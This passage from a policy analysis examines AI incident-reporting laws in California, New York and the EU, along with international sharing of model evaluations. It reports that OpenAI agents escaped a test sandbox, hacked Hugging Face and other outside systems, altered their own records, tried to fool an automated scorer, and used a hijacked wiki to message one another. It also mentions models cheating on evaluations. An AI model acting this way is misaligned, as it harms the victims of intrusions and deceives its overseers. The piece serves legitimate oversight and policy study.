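They could not tell whether the agents had deceived OpenAI, because nothing published by then showed whether the agents had tried to hide their actions. They thought the exception for evaluations arguably did not apply, since OpenAI had designed the test to elicit hacking skills, not an attack on a real company. The hardest element to satisfy was the increase in catastrophic risk. Autonomous hacking makes a model more dangerous, but so do most improvements in capability, and an intrusion with limited damage is far less severe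 than mass casualties.

The outside review published in August strengthens the case that the agents were deceptive, because it found that some had altered their own records and many aimed to fool an automated scorer. Whether the incident increased catastrophic risk is still debatable. Hundreds of agents carried out a cyberattack without human oversight and outside their developer's control, which matches two of the three kinds of conduct in the definition of catastrophic risk. But someone would have to show that this made an event with more than 50 casualties, or a billion dollars in damage, materially more likely.

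At a state hearing on 10 August, Jonathan Snow of the California Governor's Office of Emergency Services said that the attack "did not meet the threshold", according to the San Francisco news site Mission Local. He spoke 16 days before OpenAI's technical report and the outside review came out, so he could not yet have seen the published evidence of altered records. A spokesperson for the office told Mission Local that the law was not meant to make every cybersecurity incident at an AI company reportable.

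At the same hearing, Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, who chairs the committee on privacy and consumer protection, said it was unclear whether anyone was complying with SB 53. She also said that when the law passed, no frontier company had met the thresholds for an incident report. With thresholds that high, the state may receive no reports whether developers are obeying the law or ignoring it.

The exception for evaluations in California's AI law applies only to the deception category, and only to evaluations meant to bring out deception. KQED's *How OpenAI’s Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law* describes it too broadly when it reports that the law expressly excludes the kind of safety evaluation OpenAI was running. If an agent had escaped from the same hacking test and caused someone's death, the developer would have had to report it. The July attack fell below the threshold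 mainly because no one was injured.

Anthropic's incidents are even further from the American threshold, because its published findings do not suggest that Claude deceived the company to escape monitoring.

The EU's rules fit the Hugging Face attack better. The agents ran code on 41 production servers and took full control of at least one, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI says earlier signals could have prevented the Hugging Face breach*. The Code lists cyberattacks among serious cybersecurity breaches. A developer could still object that the Act's definitions take priority over the Code, so a breach must also cause one of the harms in the Act. Copying private code and credentials might count as serious harm to property, but the developer could dispute that too.

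The Next Web also points out that the duty may not apply to the unreleased model that did most of the damage. GPT-5.6 Sol, which was on the market, played a small part, and that may be enough to trigger the duty because the Code covers a model's indirect as well as direct involvement.

It is less clear whether Anthropic's cases count as serious, because the intrusions were smaller and the Code's glossary does not explain how bad a breach must be to qualify. The Commission heard about both companies' attacks before the public did. An EU official told reporters that the two developers had informed it bilaterally, according to The Financial Express' *EU in talks with OpenAI, Anthropic after rogue AI agent hacks*.

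### Near misses

On 27 June OpenAI's agents were using an internal service in ways nobody had intended, but they had not yet attacked Hugging Face. The Code defines a "near miss" as a situation that could have become a serious incident but did not. Developers must track patterns of near misses and include them in their reports on serious incidents, though not in the first report. A developer with many near misses but no serious incident does not have to report anything under this part of the Code.

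The American laws are similarly limited, since only the deception category covers an event that has harmed nobody. New York considered a wider rule in the RAISE Act as first introduced, which covered any "safety incident", according to the bill on the New York State Senate website. This could be a model acting autonomously without a user's request, the critical failure of a technical or administrative control, unauthorised use of a model, or the theft or escape of its weights.

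Under that bill, an event could count even if nobody was hurt, but it had to provide "demonstrable evidence" of a greater risk of critical harm, meaning at least 100 deaths or serious injuries or $1 billion in damage. The 27 June alert would have had a reasonable chance of qualifying as a control failure. So would Anthropic's open internet connection, at least once Claude had used it to attack real companies. The final law dropped this definition but kept the 72-hour deadline.

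The same gap applies to a case from the spring. OpenAI's agents took over a dormant German wiki for two months and used it to pass messages to one another, leaving about 17,000 posts. Outside researchers published the story in September, and OpenAI then acknowledged that it had not disclosed it, according to SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI to set misalignment disclosure rules after agents took over a wiki* (2026). The company promised a framework for reporting misaligned behaviour.

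OpenAI also filed an incident report with the European Commission. The Next Web's *OpenAI has filed an EU incident report on the hijacked German wiki* notes that the agents stole nothing and that nobody has shown measurable harm, so none of the Code's deadlines clearly applies. The Commission would not say when it received the report, so outsiders cannot judge whether OpenAI reported without undue delay.

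The OECD, an intergovernmental organisation of mostly wealthy countries, defines an AI incident as an event that has caused harm and an AI hazard as one that could plausibly lead to harm, such as a near miss. Its public monitor sorts news reports into these categories. The monitor's entry *OpenAI GPT-5.6 AI Model Deletes User Files and Databases, Causing Data Loss* (2026) classes the deletions as an incident because users lost data. AI generated the explanation, so it is weak evidence of how the OECD's experts would judge a difficult case. Neither American law would require a report of such losses unless they reached catastrophic scale or involved a kind of deception the law covers.

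The OECD has also worked on a common format for incident reports. A shared format would make it easier to compare a report filed in Brussels with one filed in Sacramento. Each law would keep its own threshold, however, so an event reported in one place might not be reported in the other.

### When the clock starts

New York's 72-hour deadline is a fifth as long as California's 15 days, but when the clock starts can matter more than how long the deadline is. The table counts the deadlines from four moments in the OpenAI case, assuming the event qualified as a reportable incident.

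| Starting point | 72 hours (New York) | 5 days (EU Code) | 15 days (California) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 27 June: alert about agents' activity | 30 June | 2 July | 12 July |
| 5 July: staff find that agents control an internal service | 8 July | 10 July | 20 July |
| 19 July: alert leads staff to the agents | 22 July | 24 July | 3 August |
| 20 July: OpenAI finds the link to Hugging Face | 23 July | 25 July | 4 August |

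If the deadlines are counted from 27 June, New York's would have expired eleven days before the intrusion into Hugging Face began, and California's would have expired during it. If they are counted from 19 July, both would have expired after the intrusion ended. OpenAI published its first notice on 21 July, within the shortest of these limits when counted from 19 July.

The 19 July alert is the natural starting point if "discovery" means realising that agents had broken into something. Willison's *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack* records that OpenAI linked the break-in on its own systems to its cybersecurity tests that day, but learned only on 20 July that Hugging Face was a victim. The Code's reporting period starts when a developer becomes aware of its model's involvement, which suggests 20 July for the Hugging Face breach.

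Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) lists the June alert among several signals that OpenAI missed or failed to act on, but it is hard to argue that any of the three reporting periods began on 27 June. New York's test is whether a developer reasonably believes that a critical safety incident has occurred, and on that day staff had reason to believe only that one might. The first row of the table therefore matters only if the law covers near misses.

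The discovery of 5 July is more likely to have required a report under the Code, because by then the agents had taken administrator-level control of one of OpenAI's own services. If that counted as a serious cybersecurity breach, the report would have been due on 10 July, the day before the agents broke into Hugging Face.

An early report might not have prevented the attack. OpenAI's on-call staff let the tests continue in June, and an official reading a short description would have known less than they did. But having to explain an alert to a regulator may make a company look at it more carefully.

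Another weakness is that all three deadlines depend on what the developer knows. Anthropic overlooked one attack for about three months and another for even longer, and no deadline would have started during that time. If the deadlines had run from 24 July, by which time Anthropic had identified its first three incidents, New York's would have expired on 27 July and California's on 8 August. Anthropic published its account between those dates, on 30 July.

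A developer that searches its records less thoroughly will face fewer deadlines. The Code tries to counter this by requiring signatories to look for incidents in police and media reports, social media, research papers and incident databases. They must also make it easier for users and other outsiders to report incidents. California and New York let the public report incidents directly, but while their agencies must review developers' reports, they may choose whether to review the public's. Hugging Face could have used such a channel in July, though it could not have named the developer responsible.

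### Who learns what

Under all three sets of rules, the report goes to a public authority. None of their reporting provisions requires the developer to tell the victim, although other laws or contracts may. A victim that has not detected an intrusion itself may therefore depend on the developer or an official choosing to warn it. Axios reported, citing the August technical report, that OpenAI's agents also reached other outsiders' systems, including those of a customer of the cloud company Modal Labs.

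The authorities also receive very different amounts of detail. California and New York ask for the date, the reasons the incident qualifies, a short plain statement of what happened, and whether it involved internal use of a model. The Code requires more, including the harm and the victims, the chain of events, and the developer's response. The developer must also provide updates on an unresolved incident at least every four weeks and file a final report, with a root cause analysis, within 60 days of resolving the incident.

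That analysis could have been valuable in July. According to The Next Web, OpenAI's technical report found that training had sometimes rewarded agents for exploiting their environment when their proper tools failed. A regulator would want to know this because other developers may be training their models in similar ways, but California's form has no question about causes.

The public sees much less than the authorities do. Incident reports are exempt from public records requests in both states. The yearly summaries must be anonymised and leave out anything that would compromise trade secrets or a developer's cybersecurity. Because so few companies build frontier models, a summary of one or two incidents could either identify the company or be too vague to be useful. Clem Delangue, Hugging Face's chief executive, wants the law to make companies publish agents' traces, the records of what engineers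 asked and what the agents did.

### Reasons to report more events, sooner

Arnold and Llerena argue that the American laws get the order of reporting and investigation backwards. It often takes an investigation to determine whether a model deceived its developer or whether an incident points to a catastrophic risk. A report is supposed to start that investigation, so if a law requires those findings first, many of the incidents that most need reporting will be missed. If a law requires reports only after deaths or enormous damage, officials will mostly receive reports of disasters they already know about from the news.

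They would instead require reports of anything likely to change the government's or the public's understanding of the risks, including unexpected events, signs of advanced capabilities in areas such as biology and hacking, and failures of safety or security. The Hugging Face attack fits all three categories. They would also extend reporting to models that only the developer uses, since those are often more capable than any model on sale and may run with fewer safeguards.

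Without a broad duty to report, nobody can tell how common such events are. When KQED wrote about the attack in July, OpenAI and Anthropic were the only frontier developers that had disclosed containment failures. KQED warned that the other developers' silence did not prove they had had none. Meta disclosed a similar breakout within days of OpenAI's announcement, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI wants California to toughen the AI law it once fought*.

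Relying on voluntary disclosure also penalises candid companies, because they attract more scrutiny than those that keep quiet. This may help explain why OpenAI has asked California to strengthen SB 53, since a stricter law would also bind its competitors. Varona (2026), in *Newsom Pitches Calif. As AI Safety Leader With Framework*, reported that on 18 November California published wide-ranging recommendations for new AI safety legislation, including ongoing oversight of developers and ways for the state to respond to emergencies.

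One argument for fast reporting is that evidence can disappear. According to act legal's *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act*, the European Commission considers that signs of a developing incident are often scattered and easily lost or overwritten by the time a developer learns of the incident. In the OpenAI case, some of the agents had altered the records. Fast reporting also helps victims, who can replace stolen credentials only once they know about the theft.

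### Objections and replies

A broad duty to report incidents could flood regulators with trivial cases. Arnold and Llerena cite METR's finding that models "routinely attempted to cheat" on its hardest tasks. If each attempt counted as an incident, a single developer could file more reports than a small state office could read.

Arnold and Llerena would limit the burden on developers by letting them report many kinds of events briefly, combine them in periodic reports, and provide details only when officials ask. The Code already allows one report to cover several similar incidents that occur close together. Legislators could also choose an easily recognised trigger, such as a model entering another organisation's systems without permission. That trigger would have covered all the attacks disclosed in July but not cheating inside a sandbox. About 100 attacks on outside organisations were known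 by mid-October, which would have been a manageable number of reports.

Legal exposure is a more serious objection, because it could discourage companies from looking for incidents. After OpenAI's public disclosure, California's attorney general announced an investigation, Alabama's sent a subpoena, and 15 states told the company to preserve its documents. Another developer might reasonably conclude that searching its old test records is too risky, especially if the reporting deadline starts to run only when it finds an incident.

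The Commission has told companies that reporting a serious incident is not an admission of wrongdoing. The EU treats reports of personal data breaches the same way, but act legal cautions that it remains to be seen whether the principle will hold in practice. In New York, confidentiality gives companies only limited reassurance, because the office that receives the reports must consider passing them to the attorney general. The attorney general can seek penalties from a large developer of up to $1 million for a first violation and up to $3 million for each later one.

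It would be better to require developers to look for problems. Arnold and Llerena warn that if a reporting duty covers only what a risk assessment finds, a company can avoid it by skipping the assessment or doing it badly, unless the law sets minimum standards. They also suggest letting companies anonymise and combine some reports, so that officials can learn from problems without punishing whoever found them. Such reports would protect companies better than a promise of confidentiality, but they would be unsuitable when a victim needs help.

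The third objection is that a fast report could reveal a flaw before anyone has fixed it. OpenAI's agents escaped through a previously unknown weakness in a service that fetched software packages. A detailed description filed within 72 hours could have helped an attacker who obtained it while other companies were still exposed.

Reporting to an authority is different from publishing, however, and a first report does not need technical detail. The American forms require only a short statement, and under the Code developers can record that they do not yet have some of the information. Reports could still leak, and an agency holding descriptions of many unrepaired flaws would be an attractive target. But keeping everything secret would leave other users of the same software unprotected, so Arnold and Llerena want governments to be able to warn vulnerable companies.

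Short deadlines can also take staff away from stopping an attack. Arnold and Llerena would allow a simple notice first and a full report later. They think many events, including ones like the Hugging Face breach, could have longer deadlines, with rapid reporting reserved for the most severe. The July timeline gives some support to prioritising wider coverage over faster reporting. OpenAI went public two days after the alert of 19 July, though none of these deadlines forced it to. But none of the three laws clearly covered the alert of 27 June, when a report could still have served as a warning.

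## Sharing information between states

An incident report filed in Brussels or Sacramento helps other governments only if somebody shares it with them. Barrot's fourth principle covers this sharing, and Australia's experience shows why a government might want it. The Indian Express' *AI leaders warn UN of security risks as systems grow more powerful* reports that Prime Minister Anthony Albanese disclosed on 23 September that an OpenAI agent had got into an Australian government website in June and reached files that were not public. RMF24's *Bez porozumienia ws. AI na szczycie ONZ* adds that the site held statistics from Medicare, the public health insurance scheme. OpenAI, the company best placed to explain the intrusion, is based in the United States.

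Barrot spoke only of "information", which could include incident alerts, evaluation results, testing methods, and access to the models themselves. A government that readily shares one of these may refuse to share another.

### What governments could share, and why they might not

Incident alerts start with the developer, or with the victim if it notices first. A quick alert lets other countries look for the same intrusion in their own systems. A government may still withhold an alert because it describes an unrepaired weakness, embarrasses an important national company, or reveals how the intelligence services learned of the incident. In an essay of 30 October, *Les Nations unies face aux puissances de l’intelligence artificielle* (2026), Barrot wrote that France would be naive to think it knew about every incident.

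Developers hold most evaluation results. Public institutes such as Britain's AISI hold the results of their own tests, and the US National Security Agency keeps its benchmarking classified. If British testers find that a model can take over a small company's network, French companies need that information as much as British ones do. But an attacker could use a detailed result to choose a model, and a rival government could use it to judge a laboratory's progress. Developers also worry about competitors. A government can avoid some of these problems by sharing the conclusion without the details, but the recipient then has to take it on trust.

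Testing methods are easier to share because they reveal little about any particular company's model. Institutes, universities and specialised firms develop them, and using the same ones makes results comparable across countries. Sharing them still carries some risk, because test questions that leak onto the internet can end up in a model's training data, after which a high score means little. A test of whether a model can help someone make a biological weapon may also contain answers that a weapon-maker would want, so institutes have good reason to exchange such tests privately.

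Access to a model is the most valuable of the four. A government with access can run its own tests instead of relying on somebody else's, and can use the model to find flaws in its own software or in other countries' software. The developer controls access, but its home government can forbid it, as the United States did in June.

### The June cut-off and the "kill switch"

On Friday 12 June, the US government used export controls to make Anthropic cut off all foreign nationals from its two most powerful models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. The order applied inside and outside the United States and covered Anthropic's foreign employees, according to Medias24's *"Guerre de l'IA", "souveraineté"*. *AI executives gather at G7 as Europeans seek checks on American dominance* (Chan, 2026) explains that the order forced the company to suspend the models for all its customers, including Americans. The administration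 cited an unspecified national security concern, which Anthropic said it did not believe justified the measure. The administration later eased the restrictions.

French politicians reacted within a day. Gabriel Attal, a former prime minister and a leading figure in the presidential race, called Anthropic the Americans' "détroit d'Ormuz" (Strait of Hormuz), through which much of the world's oil passes. On 15 June the French AI and Digital Council's *Dependence Day?* (2026) described the "kill switch", a foreign government's ability to cut off a service that other countries rely on, as no longer hypothetical. Barrot used the term in the same sense at Roland-Garros, eleven weeks after the order.

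In debates about AI safety, "kill switch" also means an emergency stop for a dangerous system. On 23 July Ted Lieu, a Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Republican, introduced the AI Kill Switch Act in the US Congress. It would let the Department of Homeland Security order the shutdown of an AI system it considered dangerous, according to *Les États-Unis veulent pouvoir couper une IA jugée hors de contrôle* (Loupia, 2026). France objects to the other kind of kill switch but supports this one, since the declaration it obtained in November commits developers to building ways to stop their models.

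The power to shut down a dangerous model could also be used for coercion. If an American official shut down a model because it had become dangerous, European customers would lose access too. They would find it hard to tell a real emergency from attempted coercion unless their own governments had seen the evidence. Sharing evaluation results and incident alerts would therefore help with the problem Barrot described to the business leaders, even if it could not prevent a cut-off.

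The French council also wrote that talk of existential risk was serving to justify locking down the most advanced models, which limits competition and makes independent audits harder. According to The National, Uljan Sharka, who runs the Italian developer Domyn, told Politico that he did not blame Trump for the order, because Anthropic had promoted its models as highly capable of finding software vulnerabilities. The council's argument is awkward for Barrot because Washington can more easily justify keeping frontier models at home if France argues convincingly that they are dangerous.

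### ENISA's wait for Mythos

ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency, had been seeking access to Mythos since before the June order. When Anthropic introduced the model in April, it gave access to about 40 partner organisations, and Britain's AISI was the only one outside the United States, according to Info.sk's *Anthropic ponúkol EÚ prístup k svojmu obávanému AI modelu Mythos* (2026). After several weeks of negotiations, the European Commission received an offer of access for ENISA at a meeting in San Francisco in late May. The two sides still had to agree on terms, including what access to EU systems Anthropic would get in return.

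The June order then complicated the talks. Bloomberg's *Anthropic gives EU access to Mythos months after model's release* (2026) reports that foreign institutions did not know whether they could use Mythos, even after Washington eased the order. On 10 September the Commission confirmed that ENISA was testing Mythos 5. The agency was also testing OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, according to BDM's *Après cinq mois de négociations, l’UE accède enfin à Claude Mythos 5* (2026).

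By then Anthropic had a newer version, Mythos 5.1, which ENISA did not receive. AISI did not receive it either, a source told Bloomberg, although AISI had been among the first institutions outside the United States to test the original. AISI's results for Mythos Preview showed that a new version can be stronger, so what a government learns about the risk from one version can soon be out of date.

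According to Techzine's *EU cybersecurity agency gains access to Anthropic Mythos* (2026), ENISA joined Project Glasswing, Anthropic's programme for organisations that use Mythos to find and repair software flaws. The programme's terms allow members to use the model only for defence, but they may share their findings with regulators, security teams and others outside the programme. ENISA's access can therefore help all 27 member states repair their software. It is less clear how far the terms let ENISA investigate the dangers of the model itself, such as whether it would attack a system without being instructed to.

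The AI Act gives the Commission the right to obtain access to some models, but it does not bind the US government. If the US ordered a company to withhold a model and the EU demanded that the company hand it over, the company would have to break American or European law or, possibly, leave the European market.

### Channels that already exist

Governments already have several ways of sharing information about AI, most of which carry methods or public information.

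The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science connects government institutes that test models. Its members have mostly exchanged methods, including through joint exercises in which several institutes test the same model and compare results. The network does not give one institute the right to access models that another is testing. For example, AISI's early access to Mythos did not help ENISA get access sooner.

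The Hiroshima AI Process, which the G7 began under Japan's presidency in 2023, has a reporting framework that companies use to describe how they assess and reduce risks in general, not to notify governments of particular incidents. In a declaration of 29 May 2026, the G7's digital ministers praised a revised version and noted that many more companies were taking part. They also promised talks with the OECD and members of the network on making risk assessments easier to compare. That would help a government interpret another country's results if it could obtain them.

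The OECD supports the Hiroshima framework. The OECD's public incident monitor gives poor early warning, because a government relying on it would have learned of the Hugging Face attack after newspapers had reported it.

Before Trump met Xi Jinping in Washington on 24 September, the United States and China considered a more direct notification system that would include AI incidents serious enough to affect national security, according to The Straits Times' *AI leaders to brief UN*. Rivals can have a strong reason to exchange alerts, because each might otherwise mistake a runaway model for a deliberate attack by the other. Such a system would not require either side to reveal how its models work.

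### From Evian to the Security Council

France held the G7 presidency in 2026 and hosted the summit at Evian days after the US order. On 17 June the leaders had lunch with the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and several smaller developers. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, asked for an international forum to set testing standards and provide impartial analysis of capabilities and risks, as SecurityWeek's *French President Urges US to Share Cutting-Edge AI* reports. Aidan Gomez, head of the Canadian developer Cohere, summed up the mood as "we need something".

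Macron said it was a "good thing" that American officials recognised the dangers of frontier models, but called their reaction "strictly nationalist". He wanted government agencies to cooperate first on security and cybersecurity. Diplomats also discussed making some countries or companies "trusted partners" with access to advanced models. Supporters told The National that sharing among partners would help keep China from catching up. The scheme would widen access but still exclude most of the world.

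Barrot set out his four principles ten weeks later. France held the presidency of the UN Security Council for September, and he used it to call a meeting on AI and international security on the 23rd. The Council had already discussed AI in 2023 and 2024. This time Barrot invited Altman, Anthropic's Dario Amodei and Clément Delangue of Hugging Face to speak. In his essay, Barrot gave the July incidents as the reason for the meeting.

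According to *安理会讨论人工智能发展与安全风险应对* (Shang and Tan, 2026), Barrot told the Council that AI capabilities should not develop faster than people's ability to understand, assess and control the risks. He also urged countries to write common rules within the United Nations and set up a global system of governance, which goes well beyond the information sharing he had proposed in Paris.

Some speakers made more specific proposals. Yoshua Bengio, a leading AI scientist who co-chairs the UN's scientific panel on AI, wanted a common definition of an incident and a shared reporting mechanism, according to Xinhua's *UN meeting calls for stronger governance, global cooperation on frontier AI* (2026). Altman asked for secure channels for governments, critical infrastructure operators and technical experts to warn one another of new vulnerabilities. Amodei proposed systems that would let states assess what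 frontier models can do. The meeting ended without an international agreement.

### The American and Chinese positions

The day before the Council met, Trump told the UN General Assembly that he rejected any "globalist scheme" to control AI and would encourage the technology while watching it closely. His science adviser, Michael Kratsios, told the Council that "you cannot govern technology you do not understand." He argued that international bodies should focus on sharing best practices so that each country can build its own expertise, and that rapid progress was no reason to pause or to create new global structures.

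This position leaves room for some of what Barrot wants. Best practices include testing methods, and the talks with China show that Washington would consider exchanging alerts about the most serious incidents. It objects mainly to common rules and to international bodies that might apply them. The United States also has more to lose from sharing than most countries, because so many of the leading developers are American. If the G7 pooled evaluation results and access, most of the information would come from American companies, and a leak from any of the other six governments could expose it.

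Kratsios's argument has a weakness, though. Governments without access to the leading models will struggle to gain the understanding he says must come first, and best practices for testing are of limited use to an institute that has no current models to test. The US government itself cut off access in June.

China's ambassador, Fu Cong, told the Council that countries should keep improving their regulations and emergency response, cooperate more across borders, and give development and security equal weight. China's support for regulation is backed by existing binding rules on algorithms, training data and the labelling of AI-generated content. Press accounts of Fu's speech do not mention an offer to share particular evaluation results or to let foreign testers examine unreleased Chinese models.

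China shares some of its technology in another way, by letting people download its open-weight models. Delangue told the Council that the model that helped Hugging Face in July was Chinese. Foreign institutes can test such a model freely, but they can't learn from its publication what the developer found in its own tests, or anything about stronger models it has not released.

Russia's deputy ambassador (Alexander Repkin in Xinhua's Chinese spelling) also stressed national control, telling the Council that each state should decide how to keep AI under human control. He said any dialogue should be between governments and rest on consensus. Requiring consensus would give each government a veto.

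### The refusal of a G7 testing group

France tried to get the G7 to create a high-level group that would test advanced models and share information about risks and incidents. According to UA.News' *US rejects France’s G7 advanced AI safety initiative* (2026), which relays a Politico report of early November, French digital minister Anne Le Hénanff told the French Senate that the United States would not join a statement with the other six countries and wanted to wait for its own assessment. An anonymous White House official called the proposal vaguely defined and said the administration was worried about unnecessary bureaucracy.

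The complaint about vagueness is hard to judge from outside. After technology ministers met by video on 20 October, France published a summary that mentioned the group and closer coordination on incident data, but the other governments did not adopt it as a joint statement. A group that tests models would need answers to the questions about access that had delayed ENISA for months, such as which versions it would receive and who could see the results.

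On 30 October, Finland's president and Norway's prime minister held a video meeting on how to keep advanced AI under control. Barrot took part and afterwards called for common rules and ways to make sure people follow them, according to El Balad. The meeting gave France a way to work with willing countries outside the G7, where the United States had blocked a common position.

The disagreement was still visible when the G7's foreign ministers met in Paris on 9 and 10 November. France had put AI safety on the programme. According to *Рубио привёз на G7 повестку Трампа* (2026), US secretary of state Marco Rubio wrote on arriving that he would promote an innovation agenda for "superintelligence", the Trump administration's preferred word for AI.

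### Macron's three priorities

On 9 November Macron brought together about 50 leaders, company heads and researchers, many of them by video, and secured the Paris Call for AI safety and security. In a post reproduced in NDTV's *Emmanuel Macron Warns Of AI Risks, Seeks Stronger Safety Measures* (2026), he summed up the commitments as three priorities, which partly overlap with Barrot's four principles.

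| Barrot, 27 August | Macron, 9 November | Main difference |
|---|---|---|
| Evaluate models before deployment | Better independent, public evaluation of the most advanced models' risks | Adds independence and publication, but sets no deadline |
| Monitor models after deployment | No separate priority | Monitoring drops out of the headline list |
| Report incidents | Better sharing of alerts after a serious incident | Limited to serious incidents |
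| Share information between states | Covered partly by the sharing of alerts | Does not specify that states share with one another |
| No separate principle, though AI must "answer for" what it does | Make developers take responsibility | Becomes a priority of its own |

Macron's wording is stronger than Barrot's on who should evaluate a model but weaker on timing, since it would allow a company to publish an independent evaluation a month after releasing the model. It also doesn't list monitoring as a separate item, which matters because alerts depend on monitoring.

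The Call is more detailed than Macron's post. According to ABC Color's *Macron reúne a gobiernos y empresas tecnológicas* (2026), evaluations under the common framework will focus particularly on cyberattacks, loss of control, and nuclear, radiological, biological and chemical risks. The signatories also promised to publish non-sensitive results in a standard format and collect them in a public repository. This would spare smaller countries some of the cost of testing models themselves. The repository's value will depend on who decides what counts as sensitive, because developers and governments have the most reason to withhold the most alarming results.

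The signatories promised better early warning of incidents and will study whether to create a dedicated mechanism for international cooperation. Governments also plan secure channels for whistleblowers, which could reveal incidents that a company has kept from the authorities. Developers agreed to let qualified independent experts evaluate their models, and policymakers agreed to clarify who is liable for large-scale damage, including cross-border damage.

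The Call covers alerts, results and methods, but the reported commitments do not give states a right to use models developed in other states. They would not stop the US government from ordering another cut-off like the one in June.

Japan, Sierra Leone, Britain and the United States took part in the meeting without signing. Stanciuc reports that Hugging Face and OpenAI signed, but Google, Meta and China did not. According to Arab48's *مخاوف من فقدان السيطرة على الذكاء الاصطناعي* (2026), the list of participants included no official EU representative. A shared alert system would need the European Commission's cooperation to cover much of Europe.

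Some countries that attended without signing still supported cooperation. Britain's prime minister, Andy Burnham, offered AISI's expertise and said he would make AI a priority of Britain's G20 presidency in 2027, according to Libnanews' *International security of the AI* (2026). Japan's prime minister, Sanae Takaichi, supported more exchange between countries on assessing risks but stressed that they could supervise models differently. Libnanews also notes that the French presidency's communiqué gave no timetable or penalties.

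Le Hénanff said France would return to the G7 talks in December, weeks before the United States took over the presidency for 2027. She also planned to pursue the idea within Europe through INESIA and Inria, the French public research institute for digital science. Both can share testing methods with their European partners without American agreement, but they would still need cooperation from the developers, and possibly from the US government, to test the most advanced American models.

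## Whether such rules slow innovation

Barrot told the business leaders that his four principles would not curb innovation or delay the spread of AI, but the press accounts include no evidence from him to support this. The promise assumes that the four measures can prevent the most serious harms, that they take little time and money, and that Europe can apply them while catching up with the United States and China.

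The first two assumptions are in tension. Evaluation, monitoring, reporting and sharing provide information, which prevents harm only if somebody acts on it. The obvious response to a bad test result is often to hold the model back. If evaluations never delayed a release, they could prevent harm only through warnings and better safeguards.

### Time and money

In 2026 Anthropic held back its Mythos-class models from general release for about four months while it improved their safeguards, though no law required this. Testing can take much less time (Anthropic's alignment review of Mythos Preview took 24 hours), so fixing the problems that tests find would account for much of any delay.

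The cost looks small for a large developer. METR used about $400,000 worth of model access to investigate the Hugging Face attack, which is less than 0.1% of the annual revenue of the smallest company that Illinois will audit. That figure excludes salaries, and an investigation differs from a test before release, so it is only a rough guide. The leading developers already test their models, so a legal duty would add little to their costs, though it might also add little to their safety.

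The clearest evidence of a heavy burden comes from another part of the AI Act, the rules for high-risk systems such as recruitment software. These were due to apply on 2 August 2026, but six days earlier an amending regulation postponed them by 16 months for stand-alone systems and 24 months for those built into regulated products. Contrepoints' *L’Europe réglemente l’innovation avant de lui permettre d’exister*, an opinion piece, calls this an admission that the EU wrote the rules before it knew what they would govern. It adds that companies had spent two years preparing for a timetable that then changed.

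The preamble to the European Parliament and Council's *Règlement du Parlement européen et du Conseil modifiant les règlements (UE) 2024/1689* (2026) says that compliance was a heavier burden than expected because technical standards and the national arrangements for checking compliance were late. The regulation softened a duty to ensure that staff understand AI, partly because it burdened small companies.

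Barrot's proposal is much closer to the EU's duties for the most advanced general-purpose models, which were not postponed, than to the duties that were. The same problem could still affect his proposal, because a duty to evaluate costs more to meet when nobody has settled what counts as an adequate evaluation, and tests of frontier models become outdated quickly.

### Products that reach Europe late

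Another fear is that developers will launch elsewhere first. Atlantico's *Siri / UE : ce “chef d’oeuvre” réglementaire* (2026) warned in June that major AI innovations could reach the European market late or not at all, using Apple's assistant Siri as its example. Such delays happen, but they may have little to do with safety testing. When Apple held back AI features from the EU in 2024, it blamed the Digital Markets Act, a competition law.

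The clearest case of Europeans losing access to frontier models is the American order of June 2026. ENISA waited months for Mythos more because of negotiations and American restrictions than because of European testing rules. However, the Commission has been able to enforce its rules on advanced models only since August, and a company that launches in Europe last does not have to explain why. The risk of late launches would be greater under certification, which the AI Act does not require for general-purpose models.

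### Guardrails and slowdowns

Guardrails like those Barrot proposed set conditions for releasing a model, while a slowdown delays development itself and a pause stops it temporarily. The difference between these measures grows over several generations of models.

Suppose a developer takes four months to build each model and normally starts the next one immediately. The table shows when its models would reach users if it had to test each one for a month before release, or wait a month before starting the next.

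| | 1st model | 3rd model | 9th model |
|---|---|---|---|
| No wait | Month 4 | Month 12 | Month 36 |
| One-month test before each release | Month 5 | Month 13 | Month 37 |
| One-month wait before starting the next model | Month 4 | Month 14 | Month 44 |

With the test, every model reaches users one month late, whereas the wait adds a month of delay with each successive model, so the ninth arrives eight months late. This supports Barrot if the developer can keep working during the test and the model passes. A small company that needs revenue from one model to pay for the next might have to stop work during the test, and a model that fails could face an open-ended delay.

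Amodei combined the two approaches on the weekend of 12 and 13 September, when he called on AI companies to slow improvements in their models' capabilities. Elon Musk, who runs xAI, and OpenAI's Sam Altman supported him, according to *EU president backs AI slowdown, to invite frontier labs for talks* (2026), a Reuters report in Business Standard. Amodei also wanted more time for testing and monitoring, according to Heine's *L'Europe entre dans le débat sur la sécurité de l'IA* (2026). His argument challenges Barrot's promise, because guardrails may not work without a slowdown if models improve faster than testers can examine them.

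Von der Leyen backed the call on 16 September in her annual speech to the European Parliament. She had not mentioned testing when she discussed AI at La REF three weeks earlier. In Parliament, she said she would invite the main frontier laboratories to discuss how the EU could support their efforts to "pace the frontier". She also promised work with Canada, Britain and others on model evaluation, early warning and security, according to Help Net Security's *Self-improving AI should slow down, von der Leyen tells EU lawmakers* (2026). In the same speech she said Europe needed more computing power, so she was asking for faster growth at home as well as guardrails and a slowdown at the frontier.

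Germany's digital ministry had already objected. A spokesperson said, "We do not consider halting development to be a viable option for Europe", according to PYMNTS's *Germany Says Europe Can’t Afford to Slow AI Development* (2026). Amodei had asked companies to slow down, not halt, but Reuters also called his proposal a "pause" when it reported von der Leyen's support. The ministry did not oppose oversight. It took the developers' warnings seriously, thought that systems able to escape their test environments would require a new policy response, and wanted the United States and China involved in international coordination.

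Someone can therefore support guardrails and still oppose a slowdown. Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, opposed a coordinated slowdown but favoured independent evaluation and tests before release, according to a Reuters report in the Emirati newspaper Al Bayan. Barrot's speech, which came before Amodei's call, is consistent with that position.

Some European technology companies and officials believed that American companies' proposal to slow AI development was meant to protect the leaders' advantage and hold down competitors, according to 新快报's *欧洲人士质疑美企提议放缓AI研发是“出于私利”* (2026), a Chinese newspaper report. Forsdick (2026), in *‘Our industry sees the risks and is concerned’*, reports that European executives at Anthropic and Microsoft joined the calls, but their support does little to answer the suspicion because they work for American companies.

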